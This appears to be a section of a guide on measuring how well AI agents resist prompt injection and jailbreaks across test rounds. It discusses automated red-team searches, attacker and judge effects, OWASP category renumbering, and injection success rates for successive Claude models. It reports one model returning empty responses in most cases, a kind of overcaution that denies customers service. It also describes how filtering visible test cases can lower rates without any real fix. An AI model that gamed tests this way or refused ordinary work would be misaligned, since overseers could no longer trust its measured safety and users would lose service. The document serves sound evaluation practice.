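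Zhang, Lv and colleagues warn that their rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in real use. For example, suppose an agent fails 2% of the probes in one category and 20% in another. Testing both equally gives an overall rate of 11%, but a search that sends four fifths of its probes to the weaker category gives 16.4% for the same agent. If the operator then fixes that category, the search moves on to the next weakest, so the overall rate may hardly fall.

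The failure rate also depends on which models act as attacker and judge. Kimi's average failure rate was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of attacker accounted for about 74% of the variation among the 49 runs, and the choice of judge for about 6%. The rest came from particular pairings. With GPT-5.5 attacking, the rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and 77% when Gemini was. Each pairing ran only once, so part of these differences may be chance. Still, a team that upgrades its attacking model between two testing rounds should expect the failure rate to change for that reason alone.

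Longer runs don't make the cumulative rates an estimate of anything outside the search. In the runs with GPT-5.5 as challenger, these rates settled, and their average moved only from 57.73% to 57.83% between the 225th and 285th probes. This shows only that more probes from the same search would not change the average.

CART is therefore most useful to the shop for finding new cases. It stores each probe's source, wording and verdict, so the shop can add a failure directly to the next dated batch of the fixed set and follow it from one version to the next.

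### Measures that one rate hides

**Time to first success** is the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs to reach a goal. Suppose testers reach 12 of 20 disclosure goals both before and after a repair, a success rate of 60% each time. If they typically needed three attempts to reach a goal before the repair and 15 after it, a successful attack now takes five times as many attempts. This matters most when each attempt costs the attacker money or risks discovery.

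Testers must include the goals they never reach when they calculate how many attempts an attack takes. Suppose they reach three goals on the 2nd, 4th and 24th attempts, an average of 10, and a repair then stops them from reaching the third within 25 attempts. Leaving out that goal lowers the average to 3, which makes the agent look easier to attack although it is now harder. The testers should record the goal as "more than 25 attempts" and report the median, or a curve of the share of goals reached after each number of attempts.

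An attack can fail because the model resisted it or because something around the model stopped it. ACEA separates the two cases. When the defending program blocks an attack, the model still answers it, and a judge scores the answer, which no one receives. For each attempt, the platform also records whether the defence refused the input, the defence changed the reply, the model refused unaided, or the attack succeeded.

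Shen and colleagues use these records to compute two rates. The defence rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker got nothing. The attributed defence rate counts only the attempts that the defence itself stopped. In one run of thirty attempts with a deliberately minimal defence, the defence rate was 100% and the attributed rate was 0%, because the model had refused every attack. A company that knew only the 100% might pay for this filter, then switch to a cheaper model and find itself unprotected. With the same filter, no attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 70% succeeded against Ministral 3B, a very small model.

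The score for a blocked attack describes something that never happened, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate the danger. The method also can't separate the two effects when a defence rewrites the attack, because the model then answers only the rewritten text.

The shop can get most of the benefit from its tool log. In the earlier disclosure example, the model tried to email a record in 12 of 60 cases and the email tool rejected 9 attempts, so 3 succeeded. Suppose that in the next testing round the model tries in 6 of 60 cases and the tool rejects 3. The disclosure rate is still 5%, but the model now makes half as many attempts and the tool stops only half of them, down from three quarters. The shop should find out what has changed in the tool, or which recipients the newer attacks use.

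### Renumbered categories

OWASP's 2026 edition of the LLM list kept all ten categories and renumbered eight, as Real Python notes. Only Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure kept their numbers. The scope changes in this table are from Invicti.

| Category in 2026 | 2025 number | 2026 number | What the 2026 number meant in 2025 | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | The same | Adds attacks hidden in images or audio, and injected text that persists in memory |
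| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | The same | None named |
| Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Supply Chain | Refers readers to the Agentic Top 10 |
| Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Includes misplaced trust in artifacts |
| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Absorbs tampering with fine-tuning |
| Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Centres on cost instead of denial of service |
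| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Adds wrong output that sets off a program's action |
| Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Covers everything in the context that users are not meant to see |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Misinformation | None |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Adds terminals and programs that load outside content automatically |

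Suppose the shop recorded a rate of 30% under "LLM06" in the spring of 2026 and 5% under "LLM06" in the winter. The spring figure is for Excessive Agency and the winter figure is for Unbounded Consumption, so a chart of the two would appear to show a large improvement without measuring a change in either category.

Category codes from different editions are easy to mix up. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, which documents a data format in one of the company's sample projects, defines a category field that accepts the codes LLM01 to LLM10 without a year. It refers to the 2025 edition, so anyone who enters 2026 codes in the same field will mix the two editions without an error message. Lists labeled with a year can also be wrong. Cyber Security News printed a 2026 list with Unbounded Consumption as LLM10 and Misinformation as LLM08, which does not match OWASP's order.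 Eric found that on August 12, after the 2026 edition had come out, OWASP's own landing page still presented the 2025 list as the newest.

The shop should give every case a permanent identifier and store the category's title and edition next to it. Titles identify categories more reliably than numbers do, but a category can keep its title while its contents change. If the testers add image attacks to the Prompt Injection cases because the 2026 edition includes them, the rate may rise even though the agent has not changed. At the first campaign under a new edition, they should report separate rates for the old and added cases, and continue the old series with the old cases only.

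The 2025 edition dropped the older category of model theft, which ends any series of results under that name. OWASP now covers copying a model under Unbounded Consumption. A tester with model theft rates from 2023 or 2024 can continue with the same cases, but has to keep them separate from the cases about cost.

### One measure across successive models

Model makers publish injection results with each release, and these can form a series if the test stays the same. The Decoder reports one such series from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model. Gray Swan ran the test, which allows the attacker 15 attempts. The table shows this series beside two other comparisons of Claude models. Digital Applied, an agency, took the coding figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5, and the computer use figures come from Xiong and colleagues.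 A dash means that the comparison did not include that model.

| Test | Attempts | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | 15 | – | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Coding agent, adaptive injection | 200 per scenario | – | 2.09% | 0.41% | – |
| Computer use, adaptive injection | Up to 10 per case | 54% | 24% | – | – |

All three results point the same way, which is fairly good evidence that newer Claude models resist injection better. The computer use result is the easiest to check, because the cases and the limit on attempts were the same and code decided whether each attack had worked. With 50 cases, the intervals are about 40% to 67% for Opus 4.6 and 14% to 37% for Opus 4.8, which do not overlap. Xiong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, so the rates leave out attacks that worked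 but kept the agent from finishing it.

Rows from different system cards can't be joined into one series, because the attacks or the coding environment probably changed between cards. Putting the 0% for Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment before the figures in Digital Applied (2026) would give 0%, 2.09% and 0.41%, as if injection resistance had fallen sharply with Opus 4.8 and then recovered.

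A difference in safeguards can also make results from two rounds hard to compare. The zero for Opus 5 in browser scenarios, for example, was measured with safeguards on. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. If the older model were tested without safeguards and the newer one with them, about 20 points of the improvement could come from the safeguards alone.

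Figures can also change after publication. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had labelled the model "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anyone who copies a rate into a series should note the document's version date.

### What else can lower a rate

An agent can become harder to attack by doing less. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in different ways. Opus 4.8 usually explained why it was declining and returned an empty response only 1% of the time. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and called tools in 20% of cases, compared with 33% for Opus 4.8. An empty response stops an injection, but it also lets an attacker use planted text to deny customers the service, as with the induced refusals described earlier. Some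 of the harmless tasks should therefore contain planted attacks, and the shop should count how often the customer still gets what she asked for.

Developers can also lower the rate by blocking specific test cases without removing the agent's underlying weakness. If they can read the fixed cases, they will be tempted to filter those phrases or add a line about those tricks to the system prompt. The shop can detect this by hiding a third of the cases from them. If the rate falls from 20% to 5% on the visible cases but only from 20% to 18% on the hidden ones, the changes have done little beyond blocking the visible cases. Model makers can cause the same problem unintentionally if a published benchmark ends up in their training data.

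The rate may also fall because testers judge the results more strictly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four kinds of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and independently re-judges every apparent success. This sensibly removes false alarms, but it doesn't recover the successes that the first judge missed, so it can only lower the rate. If the shop's testers counted 20 successes in the first campaign without a second review, and a reviewer strikes out 6 of 20 in the next, the rate falls by 30% although the agent is no better. The testers can repair the comparison by reviewing the first campaign's logs in the same way, if they kept them.
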